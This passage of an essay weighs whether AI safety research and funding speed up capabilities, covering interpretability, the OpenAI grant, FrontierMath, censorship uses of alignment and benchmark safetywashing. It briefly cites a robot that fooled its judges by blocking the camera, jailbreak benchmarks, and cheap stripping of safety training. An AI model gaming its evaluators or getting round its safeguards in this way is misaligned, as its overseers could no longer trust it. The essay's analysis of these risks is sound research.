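Most language models rely on attention, which compares each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computing that attention needs. H3 replaces most of the attention with a state space model, which carries a running summary forward and so handles long texts better. Its designers wanted the replacement to pass a recall test, in which a model sees pairs of items and must later supply the partner of one of them. To sketch how attention could solve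 the test, they drew on Anthropic's research on "induction heads", parts of a network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Hyena, a later architecture built on H3, came from the team that credited interpretability research with making its work possible.

The post concluded that neither architecture would bring powerful AI much closer, but that the risk was no longer just theoretical. One reply denied that any advance credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* similarly thought that interpretability had made no major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, and warned against treating a paper that introduces a technique as proof that the technique works. These judgements are informal, and the evidence has changed a little since then. Nvidia and other companies have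 released models that mix attention with state space layers, though that doesn't show that anyone needed interpretability research to build them. The first reply also pointed out that because so few advances last, the lack of contributions from interpretability so far is weak evidence against the risk, and a single exception could matter a great deal.

It is hard to predict which interpretability projects carry this risk. In the discussion of H3, one commenter argued that open-ended study of how language models work mostly helps capabilities, because far more people are ready to use the results for that than for alignment. He wanted researchers to focus on what models value and publish mainly those findings. But a new finding could be worth more to alignment, because that field has few working methods. Open-ended research may also uncover dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

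Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could share some dual-use findings only with people who are building safeguards, but add that this will often be a bad idea because it conflicts with scientific openness and makes the work harder for others to check and extend. Interpretability has made few visible contributions to capabilities, so a foundation that banned publication across the field would probably lose more than it gained. A review before publication makes more sense for the occasional finding that points to a more efficient or stronger design.

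### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Guest and colleagues think applicants are most likely to pass off capabilities work as safety work when a large programme has a broad scope or vague definitions. They worry about loosely sketched proposals for a "Manhattan Project" or a "CERN" for AI safety. They recommend asking applicants to explain in detail why their project reduces risk, and asking experts to look for flaws in the explanation.

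A funder may also pay a capabilities developer openly, hoping to gain influence over it. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30m over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had approached the foundation about money for safety research. The foundation instead proposed general support, as part of a partnership that gave its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. He and another board member would oversee the work on safety and governance.

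Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work aimed to advance the state of the art, and it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

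Commenters in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* disagree about what the money changed. One, who had reread messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round of funding and set up its for-profit company sooner, or that its other donors would have given more.

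An opponent compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1m and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing an impressive result that attracts large investors, so $30m buys 30 extra draws. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, the extra 30 raise its chance of at least one success from 63% to 73%. If it could already afford 1,000, they make almost no difference. The effect of the $30m therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could have obtained. Its original backers had promised up to $1bn, but the amount actually available may have been much less.

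The value of the board seat is even harder to establish. The commenter who had consulted Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter added that it is difficult to show what any board member changed, and that legal limits might prevent a fuller account. People outside the two organisations can therefore confirm that $30m went to a leading capabilities developer, but have to take the grant's main benefit on trust.

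Open Philanthropy rightly planned to ask each year whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. A similar funder could make each year's payment depend on the answer. It could also get more independent advice. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI was one of the two most important organisations of its kind. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The foundation disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it stopped publishing such relationships by default in August 2017, partly to protect people's privacy, so outsiders may now be unable to see similar ties behind a new grant.

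### Epoch AI, FrontierMath and Mechanize

Groups that measure AI may also take money from developers, although paying for measurement looks safer than paying a developer. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The next month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had set a record on it. The public learned only then that OpenAI had helped pay for the test, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported.

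Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions. OpenAI has the questions and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch holds back. A contractor's LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, reports that most contributors had expected the questions to stay private and Epoch alone to run the test. Economist Paul Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician admitting that OpenAI had the dataset and that Epoch hadn't yet verified o3's score of 25%.

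A developer can use a difficult test with known answers to see which versions of a model are improvements, even if it never trains a model on the answers. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used FrontierMath in this way. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the questions, but outsiders could not check this. How much the questions helped OpenAI, if at all, is unknown. Everyone else also learned something from the test about how fast AI was improving at mathematics. Epoch had approached several possible funders and might not have been able to afford the test without OpenAI's money.

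Epoch's stated purpose gave Open Philanthropy no way to infer the details of the OpenAI contract, but Open Philanthropy could have made its support conditional on Epoch promptly naming its other funders and saying who would own the questions.

In April 2025 several former Epoch researchers, including its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and builds simulated tasks for training AI agents. Philanthropic money had supported some of their earlier research on AI trends. The company may have been started without that money, since the researchers had skills that any AI business would have paid for. But a grant to a research group also gives its staff experience that they take with them when they change jobs.

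### Warnings that attract builders

Arguments that AI could be catastrophic usually include a claim that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners will remember mainly the power. They may then hurry to build it before anyone else does. The leading AI companies grew out of worry about AI risk, which fits this pattern, but Guest and colleagues doubt that further warnings add much now that AI already gets so much attention. They suggest that developers promise to share the benefits of powerful AI or to stay out of military uses, so that rivals have less to fear from losing. They also suggest keeping military examples out of some discussions of risk, because national security arguments tend to be about who has a technology rather than whether it is safe.

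### A false sense of security

Alignment research can also make people careless about the models they already have. Guest and colleagues give the example of a robot trained to grasp objects, which learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that the human judges thought it had succeeded. A company could make the same mistake about a chatbot that behaves well in tests, and release it. It could also fix one danger and overlook another, for example by stopping a model from giving advice on viruses but not on other pathogens.

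Success with today's models can also mislead people about future ones. Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to make Sydney less obviously hostile, but Guest and colleagues suggest the world may have been better off because it didn't. Sydney did little damage and alerted many people to the problem, whereas RLHF might have hidden it in Sydney but failed on more capable systems. People are more likely to be misled when a company exaggerates its safety work to avoid regulation or a boycott, which Guest and colleagues call safetywashing.

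Christiano argues that withholding RLHF wouldn't push companies into a deeper solution, because they will use it or some cruder fix once a problem embarrasses them. Researchers who want to study uncorrected failures can still train models without RLHF. His reply is persuasive for ordinary product faults, which companies have good reason to hide. It applies less to regulators, who may judge whether a law is necessary by how current models behave.

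The remedies are fairly cheap for a funder. Grantees can state which dangers a method addresses and whether they expect it to work on more capable models. Guest and colleagues also want outside auditors to examine risky systems, and independent experts to assess companies' safety claims in public. They advise developers to offer models through an online service, which the developers can change or withdraw if a release turns out to be a mistake.

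### Safe enough for the developer, too dangerous for everyone else

Guest and colleagues' "dangerous valley" problem can arise even if everyone knows exactly how risky a system is. Suppose a developer would make $10bn from releasing a model, and everyone else would gain another $10bn from using it. The model may also cause a disaster costing $1,000bn. The developer would bear only $50bn of that, because it can't lose more than the company is worth. It decides whether to release the model by weighing its own gain against its own expected loss. (The figures are invented.)

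| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result if it releases | Developer's decision | Society's expected result if it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5bn | Holds back | −$280bn |
| 10% | +$5bn | Releases | −$80bn |
| 1% | +$9.5bn | Releases | +$10bn |

If a developer would gain $10bn from releasing a model and lose $50bn in a disaster, it releases the model once the chance of disaster falls below 20%. If society would gain $20bn in total and lose $1tn in a disaster, the release is worthwhile for society only when the chance is below 2%. Research that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% then leaves society $80bn worse off in expectation, because the developer releases a model it would otherwise have kept back. Further research that brings the risk down to 1% makes the release worthwhile for society.

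The research causes harm only if it leads the developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. If the developer would have released the model at a 15% risk anyway, cutting the risk to 10% saves society an expected $50bn. A funder therefore needs to know what developers would do without the research. If many companies release models whatever the danger, as Casper believes, the valley is less of a reason to withhold alignment funding, because the research wouldn't change those companies' decisions.

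A funder can respond by supporting both technical research and work on the rules for releasing AI. If the law made the developer pay half the cost of a disaster ($500bn), the developer would wait until the risk fell below 2%, as society would want. That would require insurance or some other source of money, because a bankrupt company can't pay. Guest and colleagues mention a "windfall clause", under which developers give away profits above a very high level. In this example, a developer that kept only $1bn of its $10bn would also wait for a risk below 2%. To reduce the number of organisations that can take this risk on everyone else's behalf, they also recommend licences that would let a regulator block a release, better protection against the theft of models, and limits on who can use very large computing clusters.

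### Alignment to someone who means harm

Guest and colleagues call the danger from a malicious developer the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system serves. Alignment makes the system more useful to that person. It also removes a reason for caution, since even a dictator would hesitate to use an AI that might act against him.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, 2026) gives recent examples from each stage at which a company can shape a language model. Before training, the company can remove material it doesn't want the model to learn. Later, it can train the model to prefer some answers and refuse others. Once the model is in use, the company can add hidden instructions or filter the model's answers. A developer can use each of these methods to keep bomb-making instructions from users, but a government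 can also use them to suppress history or criticism.

China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are acceptable, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that it must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk had Grok's hidden instructions changed to suit his politics. One added instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", helped produce Grok's praise of Hitler. Censorship can also affect models unintentionally. Western models give somewhat censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because governments have already censored so much of the available text in it.

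This evidence shows that alignment methods work for censors, but not that safety funding gave censors those methods much sooner. Keyword filters are older than language models, and any company that wants to sell a chatbot in China has a commercial reason to develop ways of complying with censorship rules. Governments can also ban foreign models, an objection that Ball and Hackemann raise themselves. Their argument is more worrying for research that makes control easier. With methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, developers train a model on written principles instead of collecting thousands of human judgements, so a censor can change the model's behaviour by rewriting the principles. Jha and colleagues gave filtering training data as an example of safety work that suits everyone, but a government could also use it to keep a model from learning about a massacre.

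To address this problem, Guest and colleagues propose keeping powerful systems away from malicious people. Governments could deny these people licences and large computing clusters, and developers could guard their models against theft or decide not to publish the most powerful ones. In 2023 it cost only hundreds of dollars to strip most of the safety training from a model that anyone could download. These measures are useful against criminals, but they don't help when a government or the company that built the model uses it to cause harm.

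For those cases, Ball and Hackemann want tests that can reveal what a model has been made to hide without the developer's cooperation. Most existing tests cover only one country or a narrow range of topics. They also want independent auditors to see how companies align their models, and enough competing providers that people can switch. They reject a halt to alignment research because badly aligned chatbots have already contributed to suicides and more autonomous systems could do greater harm. A foundation that pays for better control of models could reasonably fund those tests too, especially since the companies and governments that censor don't want to pay for them.

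## Estimating whether a project helps on balance

A safety project that also speeds up capabilities research gives safety researchers more knowledge but less time. Whether it helps on balance depends on how much they learn from it, how much sooner AGI arrives because of it, and how much they would have learned in the lost time. A funder can compare these quantities on one page. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

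### The break-even calculation

Suppose a project adds g units of safety knowledge and brings AGI forward by d months. Near AGI's arrival, all safety research together produces s units a month. Without the project, there would be K units of safety knowledge when AGI arrived.

1. Without the project, knowledge at arrival is K.
2. With the project, it is K + g − s × d, because researchers gain g but lose d months of work.
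3. Knowledge at arrival therefore rises only if g > s × d.

Let one unit be what the field learns in its last month before AGI, so that s = 1. Suppose the project adds 0.10 units, which is what the whole field learns in three days. The project then helps only if it brings AGI forward by less than three days.

| Speed-up | Knowledge lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03 | +0.07 |
| 5 days | 0.17 | −0.07 |
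| 5 days, but others would have caused 70% of it anyway | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The last two rows describe the same project. It goes from harmful to helpful because the rows differ in what other people would have done without it, which is what a funder knows least about.

Three days of the whole field's work is a lot for one project to add. By Manifund's count, philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2025 was about $1.6m a day, so a project of average value per dollar would have to cost nearly $5m to add that much. At the same rate, a $500,000 grant adds about eight hours' worth of knowledge, and speeding up AI capabilities by more than eight hours would outweigh it.

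### What would have happened without the project

The 70% in the example could arise if AGI is 33 months away and an AI company would have found the project's method 10 months later. Suppose the method makes capabilities research 0.5% faster. If nobody else would have found it, AGI arrives about five days sooner. If the company would have found it 10 months later, the project is responsible only for the faster research during those 10 months, which brings AGI forward by a day and a half. An assessor can therefore replace one very hard question with two slightly easier ones: how much faster the method makes research, and how long it would take someone else to find it. Engineers at AI companies often have some idea how long that would take, though they may not be free to say.

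*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the alignment company Conjecture, warns against relying on this discount. Replying to Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, it points out that markets become efficient only when well-informed people work at it under heavy competition. An idea that looks obvious to its inventor may not occur to anyone else for years. AI companies compete much harder now than they did then, so the discount is easier to defend for a method that improves a product than for an unusual idea from a field those companies ignore.

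As with RLHF, the same discount applies to the safety gain. If others would have produced 70% of that gain too, the project adds only 0.03 units of benefit and 0.05 units of harm, so it is again harmful on balance. Reducing the benefit and the harm by the same percentage can never turn a net loss into a net gain. The discount helps an applicant's case only if others would have taken longer to make the safety advance than the capabilities advance, which is often true of work that companies neglect.

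Christiano expects safety research to accidentally cause only a small share of capabilities progress. If that share is 1%, a year of safety research by the whole field would bring AGI forward by less than four days, and that is the combined effect of hundreds of projects. On that assumption, the field easily passes the test, and a funder can concentrate on scrutinizing the few proposals that could have an unusually large effect on capabilities.

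Some of those would act through investment rather than ideas. One guess in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is that raising total AI investment by 2–5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or roughly three days for each 1%. To cancel its benefit, a project that adds 0.10 units would have to raise total investment by about 1%, which was $2bn–5bn on the totals assumed in that discussion. Very few grants could do that, but a method that makes a new kind of product possible might.

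### Why a day saved is not always a day lost

When a project saves capabilities researchers a day's work, AGI may arrive less than a day sooner. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which a company's computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After 18 months, the growth in computing power alone lets the company do nearly three times as much research in a day, so skipping a day's work at the start means finishing only about eight hours sooner. Better ideas also don't make chips or power stations arrive earlier. But a result that attracts new investment can bring AGI forward by more time than it saved in the laboratory.

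Each lost day may also mean losing more safety research than the field's present output suggests. By the time AGI is near, there will probably be more safety researchers, with more money and better models to study, and AI systems may do much of the work. Gan reports Dario Amodei's argument that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and tests a version of the scenario in which productivity triples over the 18 months. With s = 3, the project in the example helps on balance only if it causes a speed-up of less than one day, instead of less than three. It is unclear how far s could rise. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how much research can gain from running many AI researchers at once, and a limit on that gain would hold back safety research too.

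The right value of s also depends on which days the field loses. If safety research improves because people join the field year by year, an earlier AGI removes the last and most productive days. But if it improves because the models get better, researchers may still spend just as long with nearly AGI-level models, only sooner. They would instead lose time with today's weaker models, which is less productive.

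This second possibility leads some people to argue that a little acceleration now does no harm. Suppose a project takes away a day that safety researchers would have had with today's models, but a chip shortage later gives them back half a day with much better ones. If time with the better models is twice as useful, they lose nothing. One version of this argument, which Conjecture considers dangerous, has people try to get every possible ability out of existing models so that nobody is surprised later. The argument fails if the new abilities attract enough money to end the shortage. A cautious funder should use the higher value of s and ignore any time that researchers might get back.

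### How this differs from a safety-capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, suggest that researchers improve the ratio of safety to general capabilities. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both a safety score, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs, and a standard measure of ability, such as accuracy at classifying images. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities at all.

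The ratio and the break-even test give the same yes-or-no answer about a single project if the funder measures the ratio as g divided by d and requires it to be greater than s. Without s, there is no natural threshold for the ratio. A researcher who says that a project "advances alignment more than capabilities" is comparing two things with no common unit. To convert a benchmark gain into days, an assessor can estimate how long the field would otherwise have taken to make it. If the best score normally rises by 12 points a year, an extra 0.1 points is worth about three days, at least on that benchmark.

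The two methods can give different answers about which of several good projects is best. Suppose two projects cost the same, and s is still 1 unit a month.

| Project | Safety gain | Speed-up | Gain per day of speed-up | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tool for auditors | 0.02 | 0.1 days | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| Large programme on scalable oversight | 0.50 | 6 days | 0.08 | +0.30 |

The auditing tool has the better ratio, but the oversight programme leaves the field with far more knowledge. A project that causes no speed-up has an infinite ratio, however little it achieves. A funder with limited money should therefore rank projects by net change per dollar. The ratio is the better guide if the funder has set a limit on total speed-up, such as ten days, because the aim is then to gain as much safety as possible for each day of speed-up.

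Hendrycks and Mazeika's more cautious advice would rule out the oversight programme. They think the field can do without such projects because many neglected safety problems don't require any advance in capabilities. The estimates of speed-up are very uncertain, and an error of ten days in the oversight programme's figure would turn its gain into a loss. An error of only half a day would do the same for the auditing tool, but even that is unlikely because the tool has a much smaller effect on capabilities.

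### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats all safety knowledge as interchangeable, but *A note about differential technological development* argues that some problems take a fixed time, however many people work on them. In its simplified example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of those, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that completed all 900 shareable years but brought AGI forward by two years would pass the break-even test and still be fatal, because only 24 years would remain for the 25-year pieces.

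One commenter replied that engineering is much easier to divide among people than theory, as wartime technology shows. And if AGI is only a few years away, nobody will finish a 25-year problem with or without the project. Shorter delays could still matter, for example if a two-year study has to finish before the next one can begin. So an assessor should ask whether a speed-up would cut short any work that more money couldn't hurry.

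The calculation also ignores the risk that builds up while people wait. In Gan's model, the value of an extra month is the knowledge it adds times the risk still ahead, minus the danger of running existing models for another month. At the start of the 18 months, an extra month removes about fifty times as much risk as it adds. From about month 16 it adds more than it removes, because the models in use are already dangerous and little later risk remains to reduce. A speed-up that late could therefore be harmless or even helpful. Anyone who thinks earlier AI is good in itself would have to add that benefit separately.

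Racing could change the result more than any of the speed-ups above. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fierce competition moves both people and AI systems from safety research to capabilities. If a project made competition slightly fiercer and this cut the field's output by 1% for the last year before AGI, the field would lose 0.12 units, more than the 0.10 the project added. A commenter on the differential development note also doubted that timing is usually the main effect of research, and thought the research's influence on AI developers' attitudes might matter more.

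The calculation also assumes that developers use what the field learns. If they adopt only a quarter of it, g and s fall by the same proportion and the break-even point stays at three days. But if they are unlikely to adopt this particular project's results, perhaps because the method makes models slower, only g falls. If g falls to a quarter of its value, the break-even point drops to 18 hours.

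*Slower tech development can be about ordering* distinguishes three possible benefits of slower development: extra time for protective work, a better order of inventions, and more gradual progress. The calculation covers only the extra time. A project that makes AI progress more sudden could be harmful even if the field knows slightly more when AGI arrives.

### Asking several people

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research into what language models can do in practice (Cotra, 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). Better measurements might also help developers improve their models faster. Ajeya Cotra expected the benefits to outweigh this risk, but worried about the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic of several funders who could each go ahead alone decides for everyone, even if the others are right. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new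 RFPs* describes how she asked 47 experienced people who worked full-time on AI risk whether the funding would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive.

Few funders consult so widely, but such a vote doesn't measure how much good or harm people expect. The disaster that five people expect could outweigh the small improvement that 25 expect. The respondents also came from a single community, and some probably depended on Open Philanthropy for money.

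A funder can get more from a few assessors by asking each for a low, a middle and a high value for every input. They should answer separately before any discussion, and at least one should have built commercial models. They may find percentages easier to judge than units of knowledge. Gan assumes, based on forecasters' judgements and not on data, that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of the risk from all later models. On that assumption, a project that removed 1% of the later risk would be worth about three and a half days of safety research.

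The funder should then calculate a net result for each assessor, because averaging the inputs first hides disagreements. Suppose one assessor expects a gain of 0.08 to 0.12 units and a counterfactual speed-up of half a day to two days. That assessor's net result is between +0.01 and +0.10. Another agrees about the gain but thinks the speed-up could be as much as ten days, which lowers the bottom of the range to −0.25. The two can now see that they disagree about the speed-up, and can exchange evidence about who else is working on the method.

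Many honestly estimated ranges will include zero, so a funder who rejected every such project would give up a lot of useful research. A range of −0.02 to +0.15 is usually a reason to go ahead. A range of −0.25 to +0.10 should stop the grant if the assessors take the low end seriously and can't easily narrow the range. If −0.25 and +0.10 were the only possible outcomes, the project would do harm on average if the chance of the bad one were more than about 29%. The case for stopping is stronger when the harm would come from publication, since nobody can withdraw an idea once others have read it. It is stronger still if other well-informed funders have already turned the project down.

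Funding many projects limits the damage from misjudging any one of them, but not from misjudging s, which affects them all. If the field will learn three times as fast near AGI as the funder assumed, every project's permitted speed-up shrinks to a third. The funder should therefore repeat the calculation for all its grants with a high value of s, and reconsider any that no longer pass.

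## Testing whether a safety measure only tracks general capability

Assessors usually start from a benchmark when estimating a project's safety gain. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. A better safety score may just reflect a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked dozens of safety benchmarks to see how often this happens, and found that scores on about half of them closely followed general capability.

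### How the method works

Ren and colleagues gave each model a single score for general capability, then checked whether a safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as that score.

1. They ran 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of mathematics, medicine, common sense and similar subjects. The results form a table, or matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more just because its scores varied more.
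2. They reduced each row to one number, using the weighted sum of the 12 columns that spreads the models as far apart as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this number captured about 71% of the variation in the whole table. Mixtral 8x22B came top with 4.85, and the smallest Qwen-1.5 model came last with −7.56.
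3. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing its scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.
4. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the orders are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated.

For n models without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The ranks differ by one for four of the models, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

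Ren and colleagues also compared safety scores with the amount of computing used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26. The results were mostly similar. Computing isn't a test score, so a correlation with it can't arise merely because two tests have similar questions.

They call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, their capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the mathematics sections of two American college admission tests, the SAT and ACT, correlate at 81.5%. The 40% line is a matter of judgement, and 26 models are too few to show very reliably which side of it a benchmark falls on. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true correlation from roughly zero to nearly 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because eight of the models are versions of Qwen-1.5.

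### What rises with capability and what doesn't

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers in conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
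| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| ANLI | Answering reading questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting people's tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated strings with the same purpose | −28.4% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

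MT-Bench, a common measure of alignment, mostly measures competence because people prefer competent answers. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how the model behaves. More capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on the other two. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may generally track capability more closely than scores on tests of behaviour, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

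The robustness results show why choosing projects by subject is risky. A call for "robustness research" would cover all of the following measures, which differ in how closely they track general capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both measure whether a model withstands attempts to mislead it, but only ANLI scores track capability. For image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally confusing photographs, correlates at 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to images that an attacker has altered with small, calculated changes correlates at −41.8%.

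WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each correct answer lowers the safety score, so a strong negative correlation with general capability is expected. Ren and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing, because a stronger model won't improve the score by itself. But a team could still improve it by making the model worse at everything, or by removing ordinary biology knowledge along with the dangerous parts. A strongly negative correlation is therefore as good a reason as a strongly positive one to check whether general ability changed.

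### Two measures of calibration

Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers commonly measure calibration with the Brier score or the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. Across chat models answering MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with performance on the Brier score, but only a 20.1% correlation with performance on RMS calibration error.

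The difference comes from what the Brier score adds together. It is the average squared gap between the confidence a model gave and what happened, and it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right when it has that confidence. The first part measures calibration, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part, called refinement, shrinks towards zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated.

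Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time.

| | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confident, 60% right | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 99% confident, 90% right | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.09 |

Lower is better on both measures. The first model is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. A company could therefore train a more accurate model and present its lower Brier score as better calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may still be fair for comparing calibration methods applied to one model, but recommend RMS calibration error for comparing different models.

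RMS calibration error has limits too. If a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and 60% of them are correct, its calibration error is zero, but its users can't tell which answers to trust. The measure's correlation with accuracy also doesn't always stay below the 40% line. It was 47.9% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and adjusting how sharply the models expressed their confidence reduced it to −7.0%. Ren and colleagues write that neither the choice of questions nor this adjustment changed their results significantly, but both would have changed the verdict for a funder who applied the 40% rule strictly.

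### What a project does to a correlated measure

A correlation between a safety measure and capability across existing models doesn't show what a particular method will do. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image classifiers by their accuracy and by how well they detected unusual inputs, a task called anomaly detection. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones were also better at detection, and a method that raised accuracy only moved a model along this trend. But it was also possible to improve a model's detection without a substantial gain in accuracy. A funder who rejected all work on anomaly detection because detection scores correlate with capability would have missed that improvement.

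The distance from the trend gives a rough estimate of differential safety progress. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point on a capability test comes with an extra half point on a safety test. If a new method raises a model's capability score by two points and its safety score by nine, the capability gain would account for one of the nine points. The other eight are progress that greater capability alone wouldn't have brought.

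The same reasoning limits what we can conclude about scalable oversight from the GPQA and QuALITY results, though whether such research deserves funding is a separate question. Researchers use these question sets to study whether people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. A model's own score on GPQA rises with its capability, so an oversight experiment should keep the model fixed and compare how often its supervisors answer correctly with and without the new method. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, early measures of whether image classifiers can handle blurred or damaged pictures adjusted for general accuracy, but later ones didn't. This is a good reason not to rely on researchers to follow the rule voluntarily, but a funder can make the comparison a condition of the grant.

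A method can also speed up capabilities research even when the safety measure it improves doesn't track general capability. For example, a team might reduce jailbreaks by training a model to reason longer about each request, and the same training might make the model better at mathematics. The low correlation between jailbreak tests and general capability would not reveal that improvement.

### Low correlations that mean little

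A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation with general capability near zero. Spearman's correlation also ignores the size of differences between scores, so tiny differences between models count as much as large ones. On MACHIAVELLI, scores varied little between models.

A safety measure can have a low correlation with capability and still be poor, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* with R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of AI agents at work are safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe had a correlation of only 16% with knowledge on MMLU, which looks good by Ren and colleagues' standard. But a model that called every record safe would get full marks. The benchmark's official score has a 76% correlation with capability, and a model that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69,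 which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored. Giving equal weight to safe and unsafe records prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but the resulting measure still has a 71% correlation with capability. Telling safe behaviour from unsafe takes some capability, so a good measure of it may have to rise with capability.

A safety property that improves with capability may still need funding. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave such properties to the developers of stronger models and to work on problems that will persist. That is sensible if stronger models will improve the property enough, and in time. If greater capability cuts a chatbot's rate of dangerous errors from 10% to 1%, a million risky requests still produce 10,000 errors. More capable systems also need to meet a higher standard. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*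 (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons, which GPT-2 couldn't do. A funder can use a correlation to see whether a property improves with capability, but not whether it will be good enough by the time people depend on it.

### Newer models and different tests

Ren and colleagues based their main results on publicly downloadable language models from 2024 or earlier. The correlations with capability varied with the kind of training. Resistance to human jailbreaks correlated with capability at −79.2% among base models, which have not yet learned to converse, and at −31.4% among chat models. For IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the correlation was 16.6% among base models and 57.8% among chat models. A correlation can therefore become outdated when developers change how they train models.

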